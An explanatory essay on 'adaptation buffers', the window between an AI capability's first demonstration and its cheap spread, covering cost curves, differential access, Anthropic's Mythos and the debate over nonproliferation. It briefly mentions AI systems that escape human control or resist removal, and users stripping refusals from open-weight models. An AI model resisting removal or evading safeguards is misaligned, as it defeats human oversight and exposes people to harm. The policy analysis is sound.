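# Adaptation buffers: the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and cheap, wide access to it

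## What an adaptation buffer is

An adaptation buffer is the limited time between when people learn that an AI capability exists, or is close, and when almost anyone can get it cheaply. During this time, the capability is expensive and few organisations have it, so everyone else has some time to prepare. Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, introduced the term in April 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was concerned with terrorists and criminals who might use AI to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and she offered the buffer as an alternative to keeping such AI away from them indefinitely.

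Her definition is based on the gap between frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and models that have already spread widely. During that gap, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still put defences in place. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines "adaptation" as reducing the harm expected from a capability at a given level of spread. For example, a hospital can adapt by repairing its software before cheap hacking tools arrive. Keeping the tools secret isn't adaptation, though it may give the hospital time to make the repairs.

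### Training, running and copying a model

A developer trains a model by using a lot of computation to process a lot of data. This produces a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model responds to user input. The training cost is the cost of this computation, which the developer pays once per model. The running cost is the cost of the computation used each time the finished model does a task. A model can be very expensive to train and still cost pennies per answer.

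Who has to pay the training cost depends on how the developer shares the model. A closed model stays on the developer's own servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can charge them, refuse some of their requests, and cut them off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model file itself. Anyone can then download it without paying the training cost, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also alter the model, including so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

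Rivals can also benefit from a closed model without getting its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A closed model's customers see its outputs, so a rival can collect them in bulk and train on them, often for much less than the original developer spent.

### Two curves from one cause

Toner's chart plots cost against time. A dashed line shows the rising amount of computing power and other inputs needed to train the best model at each date. A second set of marks shows that the cost of matching a level of performance falls steeply in the years after somebody first reaches it.

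*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives figures that show both movements in a single family of models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in computation to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4, reportedly cost up to $100 million. The cost of training the best model therefore rose some twentyfold in three years, while the cost of matching GPT-3 fell tenfold in two. These ratios are rough because they rely on Mosaic's own claim and on press reports about GPT-4. Running costs follow the same pattern. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching any given benchmark score falls quickly, but much of the progress at the top has come from models that cost more to use.

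Pilz and colleagues attribute both curves to improving compute efficiency, their term for how well investment converts into performance. Hardware determines how much computation, *h(i)*, an investment of *i* dollars buys, and algorithms determine how much performance, *p = a(h(i))*, that computation yields. Engineers keep improving both hardware and algorithms, so the same investment yields higher performance next year than this year.

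That inequality can be read as a performance effect or an access effect. The performance effect is the rise in performance at a fixed level of investment. The access effect is the fall in the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, which lets more actors reach it. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects describe the same shift of a single curve, with the performance effect measured upward and the access effect measured leftward. Pilz and colleagues took the two effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which had worked them out for data. As learning methods improve, a given level of performance takes less data, and a given amount of data yields more performance.

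### Capability X

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects over time with an unnamed "Capability X", which a model acquires once its performance passes a certain threshold. Their example has three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big companies that build AI into their products, can pay for substantial training runs but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects.

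At first, nobody can afford to train a model with capability X. As efficiency improves, large investors become able to afford one, then secondary actors, and eventually a single person. By then, the large investors' models are far beyond X. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors a "critical period". This is nearly the same idea as Toner's adaptation buffer, and they published it a year and a half earlier.

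Whether an adaptation buffer is long enough to be useful depends on how fast the cost of reaching the capability falls. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost under $3 million after two years and under $80,000 after four, even if chips got no cheaper.

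Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance from capability. Performance is an objective measurement, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text it has not seen. A capability is something the model can do, such as solve a programming problem. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability may arrive abruptly. For example, a small increase in computation took language models from failing at three-digit addition to managing it. Someone who forecasts performance accurately could therefore still be badly wrong about the date of X.

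The performance effect can also help defenders. If the leaders are always ahead, they can use a stronger model to find flaws in software before anyone with a weaker model does. Pilz and colleagues attach two conditions to this. First, there must be enough room for improvement that a leader can be meaningfully ahead. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and no amount of spending since then has produced a useful lead. Second, a better model has to help the defender. This is far from certain in biology, where even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse one.

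The model rests on three simplifying assumptions, all of them false in practice. The first two are that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from new efficiencies. In fact, the leaders have increased their spending much faster than the rest and keep many of their discoveries to themselves. Both should lengthen the buffer, because the leaders reach X sooner and the followers get there no faster, or even more slowly. The third assumption is that actors can use only the models they have trained themselves. When a large investor publishes its weights, however, secondary actors and individuals get X the same day instead of one group after another, which shortens the buffer.

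### What a policy can aim at

Toner uses the two curves to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is tied to whatever the most advanced systems are at the time. A government that wants to know how fast the field is approaching human-level AI has a frontier target, and it need only watch the few organisations that can afford the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is tied to a set level of ability. Toner's examples are the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. This kind of target sits on the falling curve, so the number of people a regulator would have to watch grows every year.

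Whether a policy tool works depends on its aim. Toner thinks export controls on advanced chips are useless for preventing someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many actors can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier training run may need. She also doesn't apply the idea of a buffer to AI systems that escape human control, because the argument for it concerns people who misuse a known ability.

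Toner illustrates the difference with a comparison to nuclear weapons. She supposes that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb and how far it had to be enriched. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the specialised plants that process it. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and anyone with a large plot of land would come under suspicion. In the *Helen Toner* episode of Nathan Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, she imagined International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors entering a farmhouse because its owner had a couple of acres. Real nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb still takes a lot of scarce material and very unusual factories.

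The comparison depends on the cost continuing to fall. If the cost of a dangerous capability levelled off at, say, $50 million, inspectors could keep watching the few who can pay, and the farmhouse case would never arise. Toner's imaginary bomb also understates how hard AI is to control, because people can download AI models but not uranium.

### When the clock starts

Labenz, introducing that conversation, dated the start of a buffer from the first demonstration of a capability, typically at high cost. Toner's buffer can start earlier, at what her diagram labels a "clear forecast of capability". Her example is AI that can help a novice produce a known pathogen. In a safety document for its Deep Research system, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of this kind. Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun and that people should start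 work.

Starting the buffer at a forecast gives defenders more time, but a forecast is easier to dispute than a demonstration, and officials rarely spend large sums on a disputed danger. Few buffers will have as clear a starting date as the one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic decided to withhold from general release because of its skill at cyberattack. Anthropic published a 244-page document about the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access to selected technology partners under the name Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before others had an equivalent model.

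Even that date is the date of disclosure, and the company must have known about the capability earlier. Pilz and colleagues count from a capability's first discovery in one passage and from its disclosure in another. A water company or a hospital can start preparing only after disclosure or a credible outside forecast, so everyone else loses the months of the buffer in which only the laboratory knows about the capability.

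There may also be no adaptation buffer. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers who test a model poorly may overlook a capability until the model is in general use. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In either case, the public would learn of the capability and gain access to it at about the same time. Some capabilities are also cheap from the beginning. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took roughly a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. A dangerous biological tool that needed so little computation would never go through an expensive phase that gave people time to adapt.

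### When it ends

The end of the buffer depends on what "widely available" means, and at least three events could mark it.

The earliest of these points is usually when another developer can reproduce the capability. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. These companies don't need to match the leader's budget. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computation at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and described how poorer laboratories try to make up the difference with more efficient methods. A rival that reproduces the capability may keep its own model closed and guard it well, so most people may still lack access. But the first developer can no longer decide alone who gets access, and a hostile government may now have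 the capability within its own country. Theft of the model's weights would have the same effect sooner.

Later, anyone can download a model with the capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Once the model can be downloaded, users no longer have to go through a developer to use it. They still need somewhere to run it, and the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. A criminal gang can rent or buy these, but a cloud provider that rents them out might notice what the gang is doing.

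That last obstacle disappears when the capability runs on hardware an individual can afford to keep at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The figures for downloadable models and for models run at home come from different dates and measure general ability, so the difference between them does not show how long any particular dangerous skill takes to go from downloadable to usable at home.

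One capability can therefore have three buffers of different lengths, and the relevant one depends on which attacker the defender fears. If an electricity company is worried about a foreign intelligence service, its buffer ends when that service's country can build the model. If it is worried about organised crime, the date the model becomes available to download matters more. A lone attacker with little money may have to wait until the model can run on a gaming card. But if someone offers the downloaded model as a cheap online service without vetting customers, that wait ends almost immediately.

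The dates are imprecise because using more computation to run a model can make up for using less to train it. Epoch AI suggests, with substantial uncertainty, that a developer can use a tenth of the training computation if it uses roughly ten times as much to run the model. So a well-funded group might get a capability from an older open-weight model, by letting it work longer or running many copies, months before anyone publishes a model that has the capability cheaply, while a student with one graphics card might be unable to get it from the same older model.

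## The case for a short delay used to prepare

Toner wrote her essay in reply to an argument she often heard from people who work on AI safety. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research, they say, and at some point these skills will make it much easier to disable critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. There are enough terrorists that some will try. Society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. They conclude that the only answer is nonproliferation, a policy of stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to more people. Toner thinks the premises are basically right but the conclusion is probably wrong.

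Toner objects to keeping the restriction permanently because a fixed capability gets cheaper over time, so a government would have to watch more people every year, with less and less success. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had recently proposed such a lasting regime. But Toner also disagrees with supporters of open release who think the case against a ban is enough. If a ban would fail, attackers will get their tools anyway, and somebody has to prepare for that. She would delay the spread a little and use the time to build defences that still work once everyone has the capability.

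Some supporters of nonproliferation want something closer to this than the public debate suggests. When Toner pressed them, they often had in mind a delay of a year or two before open release, better protection against theft by China, and a head start for defenders.

### What the delay is for

The plan only makes sense if the danger eventually shrinks. Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that she thinks of the danger as a transition period rather than a permanent state. She expects attackers to move first. A disaffected teenager can try a new model almost as soon as it comes out, while thousands of American infrastructure operators have to work through very old code and complicated rules about which machines they can update and when. Even someone confident that AI will favour defenders in the long run should expect a dangerous period first.

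If a capability permanently favours attackers, though, a buffer only postpones the harm. Toner is hopeful because people feared the printing press, the telephone and television, and societies learned to live with all of them. But none of those inventions could help one person kill thousands, so this history supports her hope less well for biological weapons than for threats such as online fraud.

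Most of the defences she has in mind don't involve AI. For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these to give a rough idea of the scale of effort, not as recommendations.

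Some people told Toner that the frontier is what needs controlling, because whoever has the best AI model can always defend against the rest. She thinks this defence will work to some extent in some cases. A reader of her essay described the main difficulty as "automation isn't automatic". A better model doesn't repair a power station's software until somebody has built it into a tool and installed it. Toner similarly said on the podcast that the staff of a water plant need a well-designed product they can use without knowing much about AI, and that this matters more than how capable the best model is.

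### Two limits

Toner leaves out AI systems that escape human control partly because people have long experience with technologies that give criminals more power, but no experience with machines more capable than humans. Timing is also a problem, because a frontier system could escape and do harm before any gap had opened between the best models and the widely available ones.

She also accepts that very fast progress could make the plan fail. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could do huge damage if the buffer were very short or the defences very hard to build. She still thinks that making the most of the buffers that occur is a better use of effort than restricting access.

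### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a method for finding the right defence for a particular threat, which Toner's lists do not include. They trace harm from AI through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Measures at the first two stages change which AI exists or who has it. Adaptation covers the other three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

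They illustrate this with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a personally tailored message to trick them into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write such messages to everyone at a weapons manufacturer.

To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. The government can also prosecute people who carry out such attacks. The penalty comes only after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance because it discourages future attackers.

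Some messages will still arrive, so the company defends itself by training its staff to recognise them and installing software that flags suspicious ones. It can also limit sensitive files to a few employees and require a colleague's approval to open them, so that one stolen password is much less useful to an attacker.

The criminal may still get in and sell the weapon designs to a foreign state. To prepare for this, the company can plant false documents among the real ones beforehand. The government can make working for that state less attractive to engineers, whose unwritten knowledge the state may need to understand the designs. For an ordinary financial scam, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, suggests insurance or compensation for victims.

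Imperfect measures are more effective in combination. Suppose, for illustration, that avoidance, defence and remedy each stopped half of the attempts that reached them, and that getting past one measure made an attacker no more likely to get past the next. Only one attempt in eight would then do its full damage. These measures also work whether the criminal used a closed model or a downloaded one, so they remain useful after the buffer ends.

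Bernardi and colleagues apply the same method to a danger close to the one Toner leaves out. They imagine companies, governments and armies gradually handing important decisions to AI systems until nobody can oversee them. Avoidance would mean keeping AI out of high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, defence would mean requiring human approval, and remedy would mean removing systems that decide badly. These measures work while people still choose which decisions to hand over. They help much less against a system that resists removal, so the example doesn't really undermine Toner's decision to leave that danger out.

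They worry that readers will take their paper as a reason to drop limits on AI capabilities. They compare the problem to climate change, where governments need to cut emissions and also build flood defences. Adaptation can also fail, and they don't want developers to use it to justify risky releases.

### How quickly societies adapt

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience more broadly, to include absorbing shocks and recovering from them, and describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Researchers have only begun to work out how to measure this capacity. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) starts from the shocks a society expects and is meant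 to identify which of the society's resources and institutions would affect the outcome.

The best historical examples suggest that societies do adapt, but slowly. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped, but by then cars had been spreading for most of a century. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood its dangers. If defences against AI misuse took similarly long, a delay of a few months would make little difference.

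### Differential access

Some defences require the dangerous capability itself. A programmer has to find hidden flaws in software before she can repair them, and a model that finds them for her would also find them for a criminal. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), introduced the term "differential access" for managing who can use AI with advanced hacking skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

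The report describes three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

- **Promote access.** The developer encourages defenders to adopt a lower-risk capability, for instance by giving security start-ups early access and financial help.
- **Manage access.** The developer vets users and monitors them. Approved researchers might use a model to write working attack code so that they can fix the flaws it exploits.
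- **Deny by default.** Almost nobody can use the model directly. A government might run it and stage attacks on other organisations' systems, so that a power company learns its weaknesses without ever having the model.

The right approach also depends on the defender. The more dangerous the model, the better an organisation has to be at keeping it secure to get access, and the more its work should matter to everyone else. These requirements tend to exclude small organisations with weak security, which may need help most. Staging attacks on their behalf or giving the model to their software suppliers can help them indirectly.

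Keeping the capability from all defenders also risks what the report calls an "offensive overhang". Attackers may get a similar capability from open-weight models, theft or their own research, while defenders have nothing comparable.

### A buffer is not a plan

Ee and Kraprayoon, who both worked on the IAPS report, wrote *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) after Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of partners under Project Glasswing. They support managed access as a way to gain time, but argue that adaptation buffers "do not imply a strategy for using that time well". They compare the buffers to Covid-19 lockdowns. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many vulnerable elderly people didn't take them. When the restrictions ended, a large wave of deaths followed.

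Buffers also have drawbacks. They delay useful and sometimes life-saving products, and they give some organisations access but not others. Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims about a model they aren't allowed to use. If defenders do nothing with the time, the delay brings society very little benefit to make up for these harms.

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to organise three kinds of work. The first, which they call triage, is deciding whom to help first. Governments could start with companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers. Or they could start with the sectors where failure would do the most damage, such as energy, water, transport and communications, and consider how long each would take to repair. An electricity grid with good fail-safes might recover in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

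Then someone has to turn a model into a tool that a hospital or water company can safely use. National laboratories could test such tools on digital copies of industrial control systems, where a mistake wouldn't cut off anyone's water. The American health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

The last task is distribution. Security companies have little reason to build products for small, scattered customers with tight budgets, and many of these customers couldn't install them anyway. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying for engineers to work inside these organisations.

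Their comparison with the pandemic also shows a weakness in their proposal. The United States could mass-produce a vaccine and give everyone much the same dose, but hospitals and water plants each have different old equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that training enough skilled staff could take years. A government that starts this work only when a buffer begins will probably be late, so it has to do much of the work before any particular danger appears.

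### How long society stays exposed

A simple calculation shows how the pieces of the argument fit together. The figures are illustrative. Let *D* be the number of months it takes to build a defence, *S* the months that pass before anyone starts, and *B* the length of the buffer. Society is then exposed for

*E = D + S − B*

months, or for none if the result is negative.

Suppose a defence takes 18 months to build and the buffer lasts six. Six months is a reasonable guess for a capability that spreads through open-weight models, because Epoch AI put the recent average lag at about four months and Ee and Kraprayoon put the past trend at about eight. If work starts at the first demonstration, attackers have the capability for 12 months before the defence is ready. Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by delaying the capability's spread and by forecasting it earlier. Three months of added delay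 and a warning six months before the demonstration would cut those 12 months to three.

| Case | Buffer | Months before work starts | Months of work | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra delay or warning | 6 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Three months of added delay | 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| Added delay and a warning six months earlier | 15 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| The same, but nobody acts for six months | 15 | 6 | 18 | 9 |

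A month of delay, a month of warning and a month saved on the work have the same effect here. But delay keeps a useful product from everyone, while an earlier warning requires little more than the research behind it. This is why Toner welcomes uplift trials, experiments in which AI companies measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a biological weapon. However, six months of inaction cancels six months of warning, as the last row of the table shows.

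In the calculation, a defence is useless until it is complete, which is too pessimistic. Suppose defenders secure sites at a steady rate over the 18 months. With a six-month buffer, a third of the sites are ready when it ends, and the average site spends four months exposed. With a 15-month buffer, the average exposure falls to about a week. So a modest extension can prevent most of the exposure if work is already under way. The benefit is smaller if attackers seek out the sites that aren't ready, which is another reason to protect the most important sites early.

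The example also helps explain why Toner worries about very fast progress. Suppose the same specialists have to build every defence, one after another, and a new dangerous capability appears each year, again with a six-month buffer. The first three capabilities leave society exposed for 12, 18 and 24 months. If a new one appears every six months, the exposures last 12, 24 and 36 months.

There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. On 5 November 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate, and thought that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the change. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), which reported the estimate, cautioned that the evidence is incomplete and covers one company. Faster progress at a leading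 company won't necessarily shorten the buffer for any one capability, since its rivals may take just as long to catch up, but it makes overlapping buffers more likely, and the same defenders would then have to prepare for several capabilities at once.

### Will anyone notice in time?

An early warning requires somebody to recognise the danger early. There were signs well before Mythos was announced in April. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 marked a notable jump in February 2026. An attentive defender could have started preparing then.

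Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it, according to the policy commentator Dave Kasten, whom Hashim quotes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That month would be a sixth of a six-month buffer.

One reader of Toner's essay who works on biosecurity expected a couple of failed biological attacks before a catastrophic one. Failed attacks would at least settle any argument about whether the threat was real. But they would be a poor starting point for an adaptation buffer, because the capability may already have reached people willing to use it.

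### Will anyone act?

Governments responded to Mythos. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* describes an executive order that the US president signed on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable hacking models before release, though they can refuse. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate software repairs and promotes defensive AI for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. On 22 June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" for the spread of such models.

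Eight weeks is quick for a government, but an order only starts the work. The alliance's main advice was to repair software faster and control who can log in to what, which security specialists have recommended for years. Many organisations therefore knew what to do long before the buffer began and hadn't done it. More warning wouldn't have helped them much unless it came with money, staff or a legal obligation.

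Other sources also describe a failure to prepare. Labenz told Toner that society had done almost nothing about biological defences since the last pandemic, and she agreed. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) concludes that a wait-and-see approach to AI has failed to strengthen institutions. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US Navy secretary says that whoever moves first in cyber defence gains a "significant but perishable" advantage, but that the national security establishment is content to react.

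Some defences also depend on the public. Another of Toner's readers doubted that broad vaccines and similar measures would achieve much when many people refuse to follow health advice. This is a fair objection to plans that need everyone to take part, but it is weaker against screening DNA orders or stockpiling masks, which a government can do without every citizen's cooperation.

One reader raised the more basic objection that attackers' advantage might be too large for any defence to overcome. He described how easily security testers can drive up to a water treatment plant at night, break in and reach the drinking water. A second reader replied that such weaknesses already exist and attacks are rare, so the main limit may be how few people want to cause mass harm. Neither was sure what AI would change. The reply is reassuring only if attacks are rare because few people want to carry them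 out, rather than because those who do lack the skill. Toner's argument starts from groups that want to cause harm but lack the skill, and a cheap, capable model would help them.

Efforts to delay a capability may also compete with efforts to prepare for it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that keeping models away from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading vulnerable infrastructure. For example, if three months of added delay diverted enough resources to make the defence take four months longer, society would be exposed for one month more than without the delay.

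AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives a political explanation for this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than asking thousands of organisations to change, and slow policymaking in Washington makes that broader change even harder. The essay estimates that restriction can gain a few months at most, and predicts that governments that fail to invest in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective controls later.

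## The rival cases for lasting restriction and for open release

Toner's plan lies between two others. One would have governments permanently keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists. The other would have them let AI models spread and focus on defences. Supporters of both fear some of the same attacks, but they disagree about whether anyone could stop the spread and what the downsides of trying would be.

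### Why some capabilities might need permanent limits

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for lasting restriction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They would insist on limits only for technology that both favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If a technology favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider restriction debatable. They would let technology that helps defenders more than attackers spread widely.

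They think AI meets both conditions in biology. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, despite its limited expertise. A similar group with expert advice from an AI model might make a virus instead. Unlike sarin, a virus reproduces, so a small release could grow into a pandemic long before anyone developed a cure.

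They think the same of attacks on infrastructure, where operators can be so slow to update old software that known flaws stay open for years, sometimes decades. An attacker needs only one flaw that the operator hasn't fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

They also doubt that spending alone can give defenders the advantage. During the Cold War, the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, but never built a reliable shield. That comparison fits pandemics better than power cuts. A missile shield has to stop almost everything, but an electricity company can survive some successful attacks, as long as they don't destroy equipment such as large transformers, which can take years to replace.

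### Why spread is the default

Supporters of restriction expect dangerous AI to spread unless it is controlled, because training costs are falling and models can be leaked or stolen. A finished model fits on a portable drive, and many employees need access to it. In 2023 Meta licensed its LLaMA model to vetted researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online for anyone to download.

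Cheaper training also makes theft easier, because more companies then hold a dangerous model and a thief can choose the least protected one. If each company had, say, a 2 per cent chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 6 per cent with three companies and about 45 per cent with thirty.

Even a patch that is ready before a leak may not help much. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool they had stolen from the US National Security Agency. The agency had warned Microsoft, which issued a patch a month before publication. This gave defenders a short buffer, but many organisations hadn't installed the patch. Within months, Russian hackers used the tool in an attack on Ukraine that caused more than $10 billion of damage.

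### Chips, secrets and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues would slow the spread with three sets of measures, which they call compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small hostile states. A seller would need a licence that named the buyer, and the buyer would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips in each data centre against the records. Manufacturers would change the chips' built-in software so that a chip could estimate its position from how long signals take to reach it from several known places. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to show that a chip has left the country. The chip could then switch itself off.

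Information security protects a model's weights and the research behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to keep out well-funded terrorists and to stop employees who would leak a model on principle. They don't think companies can keep out a superpower's intelligence service. Trying would take years and drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They think publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower is to make a biological weapon.

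AI security covers safeguards in and around the model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are. A virologist could get fuller access after proving her identity and need. Some protected models withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get past their safeguards before one succeeded. Governments would test these protections, and a developer would be presumed partly responsible if its model helped somebody cause great harm.

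Users can remove these safeguards once someone publishes the model's weights. The whole plan therefore depends on one further proposal, an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Without it, a terrorist could download such a model and run it on rented machines instead of having to steal the weights or smuggle chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues think China might agree out of self-interest. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons while they were enemies. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme, because unsecured material threatened everyone. The proposal would also require less of China than a general halt, since both governments would keep their own advanced AI.

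But Chinese AI companies compete by giving their models away, while nobody had a commercial reason to give away enriched uranium. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Once such models matched an expert virologist, Beijing would have to restrain some of its most successful companies.

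### What happened with cryptography

Governments have already tried to control cryptography, a technology much like AI. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 (roughly $1 million today) for each of the machines it used to break German codes. For three decades after the war, serious work on codes needed special equipment or computers that cost millions, and American officials could keep most of it secret. In the late 1970s, academic researchers published methods that British codebreakers had already discovered in secret, but ordinary computers couldn't run them well until the early 1990s. After that, anyone could encrypt messages at home and send the software abroad over the internet, and by about 2000 the controls had collapsed.

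AI models are also expensive to design, easy to copy and cheaper to run as computers improve, so this history suggests that controls on them will weaken too. Supporters of restriction reply that encryption mostly protects people, so society lost little when control failed. If cheap computers had instead made codes easier to break than to write, banks and governments would have been in constant danger, and officials would have been right to keep codebreaking methods secret.

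That shows why a government might want control, but not how it would keep that control. Cheap computers and the internet would have spread codebreaking tools just as quickly. A country that withholds its own technology gains only the time until somebody else invents the same thing. To make a restriction permanent, it must also be able to stop other developers, including foreign ones. Nuclear controls rest partly on the threat of force against countries that defy them.

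Such enforcement is open to Toner's objection that inspectors would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. She estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster often becomes possible on a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years. Software built into a chip can report which country the chip is in, but not whether its owner is planning an attack. Toner is pessimistic about using such software against terrorists, though she thinks it might help the United States and China check that each was keeping an agreement about advanced AI.

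Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their chip measures would reduce smuggling without ending it. An imperfect restriction could still be worthwhile if each year of delay prevented some attacks. But it would need constant tightening to stay as effective, and they don't say at what point the intrusion would outweigh its benefits.

### The case for spreading the defences

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that lasting restriction would make society more fragile. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had relied on restriction instead of building defences.

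In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan compared a society's defences to an immune system. If weak models spread first, defenders meet small versions of each problem and improve as the models do. If a restriction holds for years and then fails, the first widely available model they face is very strong. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, pointed out that this assumes defenders can win in the end and that clear warnings will come if they can't. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming both, and added that if no warning came, it would most likely be because people hadn't measured the right things.

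His argument works well for online fraud, where attacks are frequent and most victims recover, but less well for an engineered pandemic, because the first one might be large. Narayanan thinks the world is in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI, and wants governments to spend heavily on preventing them.

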